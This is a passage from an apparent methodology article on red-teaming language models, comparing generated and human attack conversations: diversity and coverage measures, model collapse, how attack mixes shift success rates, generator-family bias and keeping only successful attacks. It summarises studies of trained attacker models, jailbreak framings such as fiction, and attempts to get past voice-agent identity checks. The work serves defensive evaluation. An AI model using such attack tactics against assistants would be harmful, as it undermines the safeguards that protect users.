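|---|---|---|
| Asks outright | 50% | 0% |
| Claims to have read the book | 30% | 25% |
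| Claims to be checking for a child | 20% | 25% |
| Asks for a crossword clue to the murderer's name | 0% | 25% |
| Claims to be the novel's editor | 0% | 25% |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Vendi score | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The generated set is more varied by both measures, but it contains no example of what half of the customers do.

Irrelevant text can also raise the scores. Suppose four conversations contain the same attack word for word. Their mean distance is 0 and their Vendi score is 1. The generator then gives each a different opening, about the weather, a football match, a recipe or a late train. If the embedding gives equal weight to the opening and the attack, any two conversations now have a similarity of 0.5. The mean distance rises to 0.5 and the Vendi score to 2.9, although the set still contains only one attack. Randomly assembled personas, such as the yacht captain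 in Lee and colleagues' study, are an obvious source of such text.

Friedman and Dieng recommend using their score together with a separate measure of quality. The developer can also embed a short description of the attacker's actions rather than the conversation. Comparing only attacks with the same goal also helps, because switching to a different novel then no longer counts as variety.

### Coverage and its reverse

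To measure coverage, the developer labels the held-out human conversations and the generated ones with the same attack types. The people who do the labelling should not know which conversations are human. Let *p*(*t*) be the share of human conversations of type *t*, and *q*(*t*) the share of generated ones. Then

coverage = sum of *p*(*t*) over the types that the generated set contains

unmatched share = sum of *q*(*t*) over the types that the human set lacks

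In the bookshop example, both are 50%. Without weighting, coverage would be two out of three types, which understates the gap. A single generated conversation shouldn't be enough to count a type as covered, so the developer should set a minimum number of conversations per type in advance.

Coverage also depends on how broadly the developer defines the types. If "asks for the ending" were one type, both sets would contain it and coverage would be 100%. The developer should therefore define the types before seeing the generated set, and narrowly enough to separate attacks that might succeed at different rates.

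An unmatched conversation may still be realistic, because the human set is only a sample. A type that makes up 2% of human attacks is absent from a random sample of 100 about 13% of the time. The Good–Turing estimate shows roughly how much a sample misses. It divides the number of types that occur exactly once by the number of conversations. If eight of the 100 human conversations are the only ones of their type, about 8% of further attacks by the same kind of customer will belong to types that the sample lacks. An unmatched share near 8% would then be no cause for concern, but 50% would be far too high for sampling to explain.

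Whether the excess is useful depends on the purpose of the set. If asking for a crossword clue works, the shop has found a weakness that its seeds would not have revealed. But if customers hardly ever ask for one, these conversations are drift and can distort the estimated success rate. The shop can ask people who have read many human attacks whether a customer could have written the unmatched ones. It can also look for the same types in later logs. Until a type appears in those logs, it belongs in the search for failures and not in the main estimate.

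### Whether other types can stand in for a missing one

A gap in the coverage of training data does less damage if a classifier can learn the same thing from the remaining types. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) tested this on activation probes, small classifiers that monitor a language model's conversations using its internal activations. The probes had to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, or replies that followed the user's instruction. Checkervarty tested each on four or six kinds of conversation. For each kind, the paper compared training on generated conversations of that kind alone, on the full mixture, and on the mixture without that kind.

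The table shows medians. "Half-gain size" is the number of training conversations that gave half of the eventual improvement. The last two columns show how much of the mixture's improvement remained after Checkervarty removed the kind being tested.

| The probe recognises | Half-gain size, same kind only | Half-gain size, full mixture | Improvement left, generated data | Improvement left, real data |
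|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 7 | 8 | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful replies | 7 | 18 | 90% | 76% |
| Replies that follow instructions | 11 | 117 | 67% | 51% |

In all three cases, the probes learned from a few conversations of the right kind. The cases differed in how well other kinds of conversation could substitute for it. Other kinds were poor substitutes in the instruction-following case, where a probe trained only on real examples of unjustified refusal did little better than chance on every other kind of failure to follow instructions.

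Adding more generated conversations did not bring the probes up to the performance they reached with real ones. Checkervarty measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Depending on the concept, the probes levelled off at a median of 0.99 to 1.00 with real conversations of the right kind, compared with 0.84 to 0.96 with generated ones.

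Checkervarty suggests predicting how much data a mixture needs by training a probe on one kind and testing it on the others. With *K* kinds and a test AUROC of *T*, the mixture should need about 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*) times as many samples as the right kind alone. This estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 kinds in real data, but for only 8 of 13 in generated data. For instructions, the estimate from generated data was a factor of 3.0, while the measured factor was 6.3. For all three concepts, probes transferred better between generated kinds than between real ones, perhaps because each generator wrote all its kinds in a similar style. A developer who uses generated data to decide whether a missing kind matters may therefore underestimate how much it matters.

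Checkervarty's results are about training detectors, and most of the conversations were not attacks. A type of conversation that isn't needed to train a detector can still matter when measuring an attack success rate. For example, the shop can't learn how often customers succeed by asking outright if its set contains no conversations in which they do so.

### An attacker that narrowed during training

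*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how the variety of attacks changes when the generator is trained to succeed. The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote single-message attacks on the defender, a small Phi model. The attacker was rewarded only when an attack worked, and the defender learned to refuse the successful attacks. Each of the three runs had 24 rounds of training for the attacker and 12 for the defender. After each attacker round, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals, and Tava computed the mean cosine distance between attacks with the same goal.

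| Before → after training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine distance | 0.221 → 0.143 | 0.228 → 0.137 | 0.235 → 0.143 |
| Goals on which the first attack succeeded | 4% → 73% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 81% |
| Near-copies | 4.5% → 21.2% | 3.0% → 19.2% | 0% → 13.0% |
| Average length in characters | 217 → 410 | 222 → 258 | 209 → 431 |

The success rates were measured against the original defender, so they show how much the attacker improved. The attacks became more alike as they became more effective.

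Some of the loss of variety comes from the attacks getting longer. They grew longer in all three runs, and even before training, longer attacks had more similar embeddings than shorter ones. Tava also compared attacks of similar length, which lowered the measured loss from 36–40% to 28–33%. This correction is rough because the band for the longest attacks had no upper limit, and by the end nearly all attacks in two runs fell into it.

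Runs 1 and 3 also show that two runs can have the same mean distance but very different mixes of attacks. Both ended at 0.143, but 79% of the successful training attacks in Run 1 presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical, compared with 32% in Run 3, where three other approaches each accounted for between 17% and 30%. An automatic method assigned these labels, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference is large.

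Tava acknowledges that it did not measure how many distinct templates the attacks used or how many human strategies they covered. The attacker may have lost approaches that people use, or it may have dropped variations that never worked, since its first attempts almost always failed before training. The study can't identify the cause because it had no comparison run with a different reward or a fixed defender. The researchers also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the margins of error look smaller than they are.

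In two of the runs, variety rose at first, to 141% of its starting value after one update in Run 1 and 166% after two updates in Run 2. A developer who checked only at those points would have concluded that training made the attacks more varied.

### Generating from generated conversations

A set can also lose variety when nothing rewards successful attacks. Suppose two of the shop's 100 conversations ask for a crossword clue, and the shop uses all 100 as seeds for the next round. If each new conversation copies the approach of a randomly chosen old one, the crossword clue disappears in the first round about 13% of the time and by the fifth round about half the time. Once it is gone, copying can't bring it back. The average share of crossword clues over many runs of the whole process would still be 2%, so that average would not reveal the loss.

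Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, apply this argument to models trained on the output of earlier models. They call the resulting decline model collapse. A model first loses information about rare events, and later its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less. They prove that if each model learns its training data perfectly and each generation has a fixed number of samples, the data must eventually become a single value repeated forever.

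They also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, and trained the next model on that dataset. Over the generations, the models produced more and more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some errors it would never have produced. Performance on the original task fell, but only slightly when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation.

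In most of this early work, each generation's data replaced the previous data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that in practice data accumulate. They trained small language models on short children's stories. When synthetic stories replaced the old ones, the error on test stories rose with each generation. Making the synthetic dataset larger each time slowed the rise but didn't stop it. When they added the synthetic stories to the original ones, the error stayed level or fell.

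They prove why for a simple linear model. If new data are added to the old, the error that generation *i* adds shrinks in proportion to 1/*i*², and the total stays bounded because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64. If new data replace the old, every generation adds about the same error and the total grows without limit.

Rare features can disappear even when error stays stable. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a face generator, accumulating data preserved major differences such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. A rare attack type could disappear from a generated set in the same way.

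Later papers differ on how much human data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that a small, fixed share of real data can't stop the decline, though enough human data can. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can keep a model from improving further. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a model trained on accumulated data can still end up worse than one trained on real data alone. These findings conflict less than they seem, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as collapsed only if its error grows from one generation to the next. A model can stop improving, or perform worse than one trained on real data, without meeting that definition.

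### What carries over to repeated prompting

These results all concern training, so they apply to a developer who repeatedly fine-tunes a generator on its own conversations. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) counts this as part of the same loop. Most developers only put earlier outputs into the next prompt, which doesn't change the generator.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, studied what happens then. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and that prediction and asked again, repeating this for 12 rounds to form a chain. They ran 100 such chains. If the model combines what it reads with its prior expectations as probability theory prescribes, the influence of the starting point should gradually fade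 until the answers reflect only those expectations. Across nine tasks of this kind, GPT-4's answers settled within 1 to 11 rounds. In a task about coin flips, chains that started with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads drifted towards 0% or 100%.

Zhu and Griffiths say that this is not model collapse, because no model is being trained. The answers can remain varied, but the variety comes from the model instead of the starting data. If attack conversations behave similarly, repeated prompting would replace the customers' mix of attacks with the generator's prior about how customers attack. The speed of this change could be quite different, since each round in these experiments passed on only a few numbers, while a developer passes on whole conversations.

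The argument about rare types also applies here, because each prompt has room for only some of the available examples. A lost type can reappear, though, since a generator can produce an approach that none of its examples contain. The proof that accumulated data limit the error does not apply, because it concerns fitted models. Keeping human seeds in every prompt is still sensible, but none of these experiments tested it on attacks. It is safest to generate every conversation directly from human seeds. A developer who reuses generated conversations as examples should check each round.

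### Checks for each round and a rule for stopping

The checks need a set of human conversations reserved for development, separate from the final test set. After each round, the developer can take a random sample of fixed size and do the following:

- Count near-copies and distinct goals.
- Compute the Vendi score for attacks on the same goal, comparing attacks of similar length.
- Count the conversations of each human attack type, including the rare ones.
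- Calculate the unmatched share and have someone read some of the unmatched conversations.

Counting the types separately matters because the loss may be uneven. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which training on synthetic data removes the rare end of a distribution instead of reducing all of it equally.

The developer should compare variety in each round with the first round, because a loss of 5% per round compounds to 26% after six rounds. A single measurement is also not reliable enough for a decision. In Tava's first run, variety recovered from 66% to 83% of its starting value within two updates.

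A reasonable rule, set before the first round, is to stop if either of two drops appears in two separate samples from the same round. The first is a Vendi score below 75% of its first-round value, a threshold that follows Tava's and is equally arbitrary. The second is a loss of human attack types: a type with at least ten conversations in the first round falls below half that number, or a type with fewer than ten disappears. The developer then discards that round and returns to the human seeds.

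The bookshop might get these invented results from samples of 200 conversations:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score for attacks on the same goal | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Near-copies | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Customers who ask outright | 62 | 48 | 24 |
| Unmatched share | 9% | 17% | 31% |

Variety is higher in round 3 than in round 1, and every human type still appears. But the number of customers who ask outright has fallen below 31, half its original value. A second sample from round 3 contains 27 of them, so the shop discards the round and starts the next one from its customers' own conversations.

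## How a changed mix of attacks changes the measured success rate

The bookshop discarded its third round because too few of the generated customers asked outright who the murderer was. The shortage's effect on the attack success rate (here counted per conversation) depends on how well asking outright works compared with other approaches. The mix would not affect the rate if every approach succeeded equally often, but if some work better than others, a generator that writes more of the successful ones raises the rate, even when each generated attack is as effective as its human counterpart.

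### Splitting the difference

Let *p*(*t*) be the share of human attacks that belong to type *t*, and *a*(*t*) the share of those that succeed. Let *q*(*t*) and *b*(*t*) be the same quantities for the synthetic set. Each set's overall rate is the sum of share times success over all types:

human ASR = Σ *p*(*t*) *a*(*t*)

synthetic ASR = Σ *q*(*t*) *b*(*t*)

It helps to calculate a third rate, Σ *q*(*t*) *a*(*t*), which is how often human attacks would succeed if people chose their approaches in the generator's proportions. Putting it between the other two splits the difference into a part due to the mix and a part due to success within types:

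synthetic ASR − human ASR = Σ [*q*(*t*) − *p*(*t*)] *a*(*t*) + Σ *q*(*t*) [*b*(*t*) − *a*(*t*)]

In the shop's earlier comparison, 30% of the real customers and 60% of the generated ones claimed to have read the book. Suppose the success rates were as follows.

| | Human share | Human success | Generated share | Generated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have read the book | 30% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
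| Other approaches | 70% | 10% | 40% | 8% |
| Whole set | 100% | 19% | 100% | 33.2% |

If the human attacks were mixed in the generator's proportions, they would succeed 28% of the time (0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10%). The change in mix therefore accounts for 9.0 points of the 14.2-point difference between the sets, and changes within attack types account for the other 5.2. Reweighting the synthetic set can remove only the 9.0 points.

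*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the same formula to explain why an algorithm does worse on new data. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) relates such splits to the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists have used since 1973 to analyse gaps between groups.

The mix part is at most the total variation distance between the two mixes times the gap in success rate between the most and least successful types. Here that limit is 0.3 × 30 = 9 points, and the mix part equals it because the example has only two types. A developer who knows the two mixes but knows the success rates only roughly can still use this limit.

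The split depends on the order of the calculation. If the shop changes the success rates first and keeps the human mix, the total rises by 1.6 points, and switching to the new mix then adds 12.6. Each part differs from its earlier value by 3.6 points because the generator wrote more of the attack type that it also made more effective. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) notes that two such changes can compound, and divides the total so that the parts always add up to it. Averaging the results from the two orders also gives parts that add up to the total, with 10.8 points for the mix and 3.4 for changes within types.

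How much of a change in success rate the developer attributes to the mix also depends on how finely they define the types of attack. Suppose half of the real customers who claim to have read the book then ask about the sequel, which works 60% of the time, and the other half just insist, which works 20% of the time. If three quarters of the generated customers ask about the sequel, the success rate rises from 40% to 50%, although neither tactic has become more effective. A developer who counts the two tactics as separate types would attribute that ten-point rise to the mix.

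An attack type that is absent from the human set has no human success rate to compare. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) handles such gaps by comparing outcomes only on inputs that both datasets cover and attributing the rest of the difference to the change in inputs. In the shop example, any effect of the generated requests for a crossword clue would then be attributed entirely to the changed mix.

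Small human samples make the within-type part very uncertain. If the shop had 100 human conversations, the attacker would claim to have read the book in only 30 of them, and the 40% success rate for those 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 points. Sampling error in the human conversations alone would put a margin of about 11 points on the within-type part, which is only 5.2 points, so the shop couldn't tell whether its generated attacks were more effective than human ones.

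### How a change of mix can reverse a ranking

When a developer compares two models to see which is safer, drift affects them unequally if they have different weaknesses. In this second example, the success rate for each attack type is the same for human and generated attacks, and only the mix changes.

| | Claims to have read the book | Other approaches | ASR with human mix | ASR with generated mix |
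|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 40% | 5% | 15.5% | 26% |
| Assistant B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Assistant A is safer with real customers, but the shop would choose B if it relied on the generated set. The ranking changes when about 43% of customers claim to have read the book. If A had the lower attack success rate on both types, it would rank as safer under any mix, as long as both assistants faced the same one.

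Live generators choose tactics in response to the replies, so two assistants can face different mixes of attacks. Suppose attacks on assistant C succeed 40% of the time when the customer claims to have read the book and 10% otherwise, while the figures for assistant D are 50% and 15%. C is safer against both types. But if C's refusals push the generator towards the stronger tactic, so that it makes up 60% of the attacks on C and only 30% of those on D, C's overall rate is 28% and D's is 25.5%. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which can be detected by comparing the rates for each type of attack.

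Reversals also occur in published results. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, tested six models in seven languages. In English, attacks succeeded 37.6% of the time against Command R+ and 41.5% against Llama 3.1 70B. Averaged over all seven languages, the rates were 53.0% for Command R+ and 46.2% for Llama. Command R+ is therefore safer only if more than about 69% of attacks are in English, assuming the rest are spread evenly over the other six languages.

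In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured how far a model chosen on the wrong categories can fall short of the best one. They used results for 44 models on 393 test cases in seven categories from HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests. They chose the model with the fewest harmful responses on some categories and scored it on the rest. On average, 11.3% of its responses there were harmful, while the best model in hindsight had none. Picking the best model in hindsight always widens the gap, but the gap was only 3.1 points when they split the same cases at random instead of by category. With pools of just two models, it was 4.5 points by category and 0.3 at random. Leaving out whole categories is a more severe change than most drift, and the gap for pools of two ranged from about 1 to 12 points depending on which categories they left out.

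Small reversals can also be due to chance. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) tested the faithfulness of two Llama models with three types of prompt. The smaller model failed slightly more often than the larger one on the type with the lowest success rate (3.85% against 3.35%) and slightly less often on the type with the highest (7.60% against 7.90%). The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so these differences are not evidence of a real reversal. But for both models, the highest success rate was about twice the lowest or more, so the mix of prompt types would strongly affect the overall rate.

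### Amazon's comparison of human and generated openings

Singhania and colleagues at Amazon also compared human and generated attacks. Their method, MM-ART, starts with an opening message and has a language model write the rest of the attack. People wrote 117 openings in seven categories of harm. The researchers made two synthetic sets by showing a model five of these openings from one category at a time and asking for more. Mistral 7B, given two sentences of simple instructions, wrote 100 openings per category. Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model given more elaborate instructions and a role to play, wrote 70. The fourth set, Multi-Jail, is a public benchmark of mostly human-written prompts.

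Mixtral wrote the four messages after each opening, responding each time to the tested model. Even in the "human" conversations, then, a human wrote only the first message. Mixtral worked in English, and a translation program converted the messages and replies for the other six languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the replies in English, and an attack counted as successful if any reply in the conversation was unsafe. The success rate after one turn is the cleanest comparison of human and generated writing, because Mixtral wrote the later messages in both kinds of conversation.

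The rates below are averages over the six tested models.

| | Human | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B | Multi-Jail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of openings | 117 | 700 | 490 | 178 |
| ASR after one turn, English | 25.9% | 17.1% | 33.4% | 17.9% |
| ASR after five turns, English | 44.7% | 36.3% | 49.6% | 33.0% |
| ASR after one turn, all languages | 32.6% | 24.9% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| ASR after five turns, all languages | 60.8% | 50.8% | 61.9% | 45.4% |
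| First message refused | 11.6% | 27.8% | 27.3% | 49.2% |
| Mean cosine distance | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Self-BLEU | 1.8 | 3.45 | 3.44 | 4.22 |

After a single turn, one synthetic set has a higher attack success rate than the human set and the other has a lower one, although both came from the same human openings. Singhania and colleagues conclude that their generated openings match human ones in quality. The Mixtral set's overall success rate after five turns is consistent with that conclusion because it matches the human set's, but the two sets differ in ways the overall rate doesn't show.

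One difference between the human and synthetic sets is their mix of categories. Misinformation makes up 40% of the human openings (47 of 117), while each synthetic set splits its openings equally among the seven categories, with 14% in each. The total variation distance between the human and synthetic mixes is about 0.33. If attacks in the easiest category succeeded 30 percentage points more often than those in the hardest, the mix could change the overall success rate by up to 10 points. The actual effect is probably smaller, because the two categories that are more common in the human set, misinformation and inclusivity, had middling success rates. Singhania and colleagues do not report the success rate in each category for each set of openings, which would be needed to calculate the effect.

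The two synthetic sets have identical shares of all seven categories, so the 13.3-point gap between their success rates after five turns in English comes entirely from differences within categories. The researchers changed the generator and the instructions together, so we cannot tell from the results how much a developer would gain from changing only one. They left out the other two pairings of generator and instructions because Mistral 7B wrote irrelevant prompts with the elaborate instructions, and simple instructions gave no better results with more capable models.

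First-turn refusals account for more of the difference between the sets. Across all the sets, only 6.6% of conversations that began with a refusal succeeded. If that figure holds for each set, the other conversations succeeded about 68% of the time with human openings, 68% with Mistral's and 83% with Mixtral's. The 10-point gap between the human and Mistral sets then comes almost entirely from the extra refusals in the Mistral set. Refusals lowered the Mixtral set's success rate by about as much, but its other conversations succeeded often enough to make up for it. Because a refusal is the target model's response and not an attack type, this calculation shows only where the differences arise, not what causes them. It does suggest that developers should record first-turn refusals separately, since two sets can have nearly equal success rates for different reasons.

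The human openings were also the most varied by both measures, although they were by far the fewest. Privacy had only six human openings to use as seeds, so only six different sets of five examples were possible. One generator had to produce 100 privacy openings from these sets, and the other had to produce 70. The researchers calculated variety on random samples of ten openings per category, but three of the human categories contain fewer than ten. If they used smaller samples for those categories, the Self-BLEU score overstates how varied the human openings are.

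The text and the appendix tables sometimes disagree. The text reports a 55.4% success rate for Multi-Jail and calls it the lowest of the four sets, but the table lists 45.4%. The table must be right, because 55.4% would be higher than Mistral's rate. The text also reports a 13-point gap between the synthetic sets, which matches the table for English, but the gap across all languages is 11.1 points. Another source of disagreement may be that the tables include the two smallest Llama models, while much of the discussion leaves them out. The reported averages for non-Latin scripts cover only Hindi and Japanese, although one label includes Arabic. In a breakdown by model, six of the success rates after one turn are identical to those after five, which looks like a copying error.

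Even if the figures are correct, 117 openings are too few to settle the comparison between the human and Mixtral sets. The English rate for the human set has a margin of error of 4 to 9 points, depending on how often the six models fail on the same openings, and it differs from the rate for Mixtral's set by 4.9 points. The openings also came from one group of people, who may not resemble other attackers.

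### People and generators attacking the same systems

In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) compared complete attacks by humans with complete generated attacks. They tested seven models as voice agents in simulated banking, IT support and logistics. GPT-4o played a caller with one of five personas and adapted to the agent's replies. Three people then pursued the same kinds of goal, with the same limit of ten turns. The table gives averages over the seven models, calculated from the published rates, for agents that could read customer records directly.

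| Attacker's goal | Generated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the identity check | 13.5% | 17.7% |
| Obtain private data | 19.1% | 19.4% |
| Gain extra privileges | 14.5% | 14.9% |
| Plant false information | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Waste the agent's time on unrelated requests | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | 22.7% | 23.3% |

The overall averages for human and generated attacks are almost equal because each goal has the same weight. People did better than generated attacks on identity checks against all seven models. Li, Chen and Wei suggest that people are better at improvising around the agent's questions. If 80% of a bank's real attackers tried to get past the identity check and the rest were spread evenly over the other goals, the success rate would be 19.1% for human attacks and 15.8% for generated ones.

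Some rankings changed too. GPT-4o's attempts to waste the agents' time succeeded more often against Gemini 2.5 Flash (43.4%) than against Gemini 2.5 Pro (36.8%), while human callers succeeded more often against Pro (41.0%) than against Flash (37.0%).

Three people are a very small sample of attackers, and the study does not give their skill or the number of calls they made. The generated callers used synthetic speech, so voice and delivery changed along with the words. GPT-4o was also the judge. The number of generated calls is unclear, because the described design of 50 calls per goal and model can only give rates that are multiples of 2%, and many of the published rates are not. The small differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

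Older results show a much larger human advantage. A review quoted in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that people succeeded against three defended models 51.7%, 75.4% and 87.9% of the time, while a combination of automated attacks succeeded 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3% of the time. These figures appear to come from the 2024 study behind MHJ, in which the attackers were experienced professionals who had half an hour per attempt. More than 90% of their successes on the same requests took more than one turn. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of human authorship from the effects of skill, time and multi-turn conversation. The automated attacks also predate today's generators.

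Automated attempts did better overall than manual ones on the platform studied in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. Automation helped most where the attacker had to search systematically, while manual attempts sometimes did better on tasks that needed creative reasoning, so the mix of challenges affects which method looks better. Successful manual attempts were also often faster, by a factor of 5.2 in the median case. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adds that comparing human and automated attacks is difficult because human skill varies widely and an automated attempt costs far less than a human one.

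*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports a small experiment that changed the wording of harmful forum posts while keeping their content nearly fixed. Language models rewrote 200 posts, and the researchers kept the 184 rewrites that a classifier still flagged as harmful. Tests on the originals and the rewrites found no significant differences. With only 184 pairs, the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points. If the original and its rewrite had different outcomes in a fifth of the pairs, the margin of error would be about 6 points. The posts were also material for harmless tasks, not attempts at persuasion, so the experiment can't show whether a generator chooses or carries out an attack as a person would.

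Whether generated attacks succeed more or less often than human ones depends on the generator in MM-ART and on the attacker's goal in the voice-agent study. These comparisons therefore do not support a general rule, and a developer who raised or lowered every synthetic success rate by a fixed amount would make some of them less accurate.

### When the generator and the tested model are related

The choice of generator affects the success rate because some generators are better attackers than others. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and tested models and found that average success rose with the attacker's general ability. A developer who switches to a stronger generator between two tests can therefore measure a rise in attack success even if the tested model hasn't changed.

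A generator may also produce attacks that are unusually easy or hard for models from its own family. The best evidence of such effects comes from tests of ability. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write benchmarks and then take all of them. They divided each model's score by the seven-model average and calculated the same ratio on a human-written benchmark. A model's ratio was higher on its own benchmark than on the human-written one, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

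Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this advantage, 67% in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, to wrong answer keys. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test. Attack prompts have no answer key, so this effect doesn't apply to them directly, although a judge from the same family could introduce a similar error. The rest comes from choosing topics the model is good at and writing in a familiar style, and both could affect attacks.

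*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of a model writing a test from the effect of it judging the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts, and all three translated them. When an independent program scored the translations, each model ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts, averaged over four language pairs. When the models also judged the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and each model ranked itself first.

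The bias was strongest in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, where each model's texts followed its own repetitive patterns. In a test with English and Korean chat prompts, the bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher. Choosing the most varied texts reduced the bias, which is another reason to measure variety before using a synthetic set.

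None of this shows whether attacks written in a model's own style succeed more or less often against it. The model might detect such an attack and refuse, or it might interpret the attack more accurately and comply. In Sheoran and Hao's medical test, Claude Sonnet's attacks on itself worked better than GPT-4o-mini's, but that may be because Claude was the stronger attacker.

The developer can separate family effects from strength by pairing generators and tested models from two families in all four ways. Let *r*(*A*, *B*) be the success rate when a generator from family *A* attacks a model from family *B*. The family effect is then

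½ [*r*(*A*, *A*) + *r*(*B*, *B*)] − ½ [*r*(*A*, *B*) + *r*(*B*, *A*)]

Each generator and each tested model appears once in the matched pairs and once in the mismatched pairs, so constant differences in attacking strength or robustness cancel out when the mismatched average is subtracted from the matched one. If the matched pairs give 20% and 35% and the mismatched pairs give 30% and 35%, the family effect is −5 points, and testing a model only with attacks from a generator in its own family would make it look safer than it is.

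Li, Chen and Wei's voice-agent study allows a partial check because it repeated the generated attacks with Grok 4.1 instead of GPT-4o as the caller. If GPT-4o had been unusually weak or strong against OpenAI's own models, this switch should have changed their results more than those of the other models. Averaged over the five goals, the success rate stayed at about 22.2% for the two OpenAI models and rose from 22.9% to 23.1% for the other five. These results show no sign of a family effect, but the test covers only one family, and its precision is hard to judge because the number of calls is unclear.

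The bias is more predictable when the developer has already used the generator to train the defence. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacker and a defender against each other. As expected, the defender was relatively robust against that attacker. Testing a defended model with attacks from the same generator would therefore understate the attack success rate, and could make the model look safer than a rival that was not trained against that generator.

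The developer should therefore test with at least two generators that were not used to train the defence, preferably from families other than the tested model's, and report a success rate for each. The judge should come from a different family too. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tend to give higher scores to answers from their own families, so if the only judge is a related model, its bias could be mistaken for a difference between attacks.

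## What happens when only successful attacks are kept

The success rate for each generator also depends on which of its conversations the developer keeps. Many developers run the candidates against one or more models and drop the ones that fail. They do this partly because a failed attack reveals no weakness, yet running it on every future model takes as much compute as running a successful one. Some failures are also poor conversations that drift from their goal halfway through. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, count a high average attack success rate among the requirements for a good safety benchmark, because a set that seldom succeeds exposes few vulnerabilities.

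A developer who keeps only successful attacks partly determines the attack success rate measured on the resulting set. The rate then reflects how difficult the developer has made the set rather than how often any group of attackers succeeds.

### Luck and strength

Suppose the bookshop generates 1,000 candidate conversations and runs each once against its assistant. The shop doesn't know it, but 800 are weak and get the ending 5% of the time, and 200 are strong and get it 50% of the time. On average, 40 weak and 100 strong conversations succeed, for a success rate of 14%. The shop keeps these 140 and discards the rest. If it reruns them on the same assistant, about 2 weak and 50 strong conversations succeed again, for a success rate of 37%.

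| What the shop measures | ASR |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 candidates, one try each | 14% |
| The 140 it kept, on the try that selected them | 100% |
| The 140 it kept, on a new try | 37% |

The rise from 14% to 37% is real, because strong conversations make up 20% of the pool and 71% of the kept set. The remaining 63 points are luck and disappear on the rerun. If the chance of success *p* varies between candidates with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the expected rate on a rerun is

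E[*p*²] / E[*p*] = *μ* + *σ*²/*μ*

In the example, this is 0.14 + 0.0324/0.14 = 0.37. If every candidate had the same 14% chance, the variance would be zero, and the kept and discarded conversations would both succeed 14% of the time on the rerun.

The success rate on a new try also depends on the selection rule. If the shop tried each candidate ten times and kept any that succeeded at least once, it would keep about 521 conversations, most of them weak, and only 22% would succeed on a new try. If it instead required at least three successes in four tries, it would keep about 63, nearly all strong, and 50% would succeed on a new try. The stricter rule removes weak conversations that succeeded by luck, but it also loses 137 of the 200 strong ones.

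Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows the effect on real models. They used existing attack methods to turn 200 harmful goals into a large pool of prompts, then chose 500 prompts in several ways. They used four small open models for selection and ten other models for testing. The table gives the results for single-message attacks. Two models count as separated if the 95% confidence intervals of their attack success rates don't overlap.

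| How they chose the 500 prompts | ASR | Pairs of models separated | Goals covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 39 of 45 | 95% |
| Those that beat the most selection models | 81.8% | 32 of 45 | 77.5% |
| The best for each goal in turn | 73.3% | 38 of 45 | 100% |
| One per goal, then the most successful | 80.3% | 34 of 45 | 100% |

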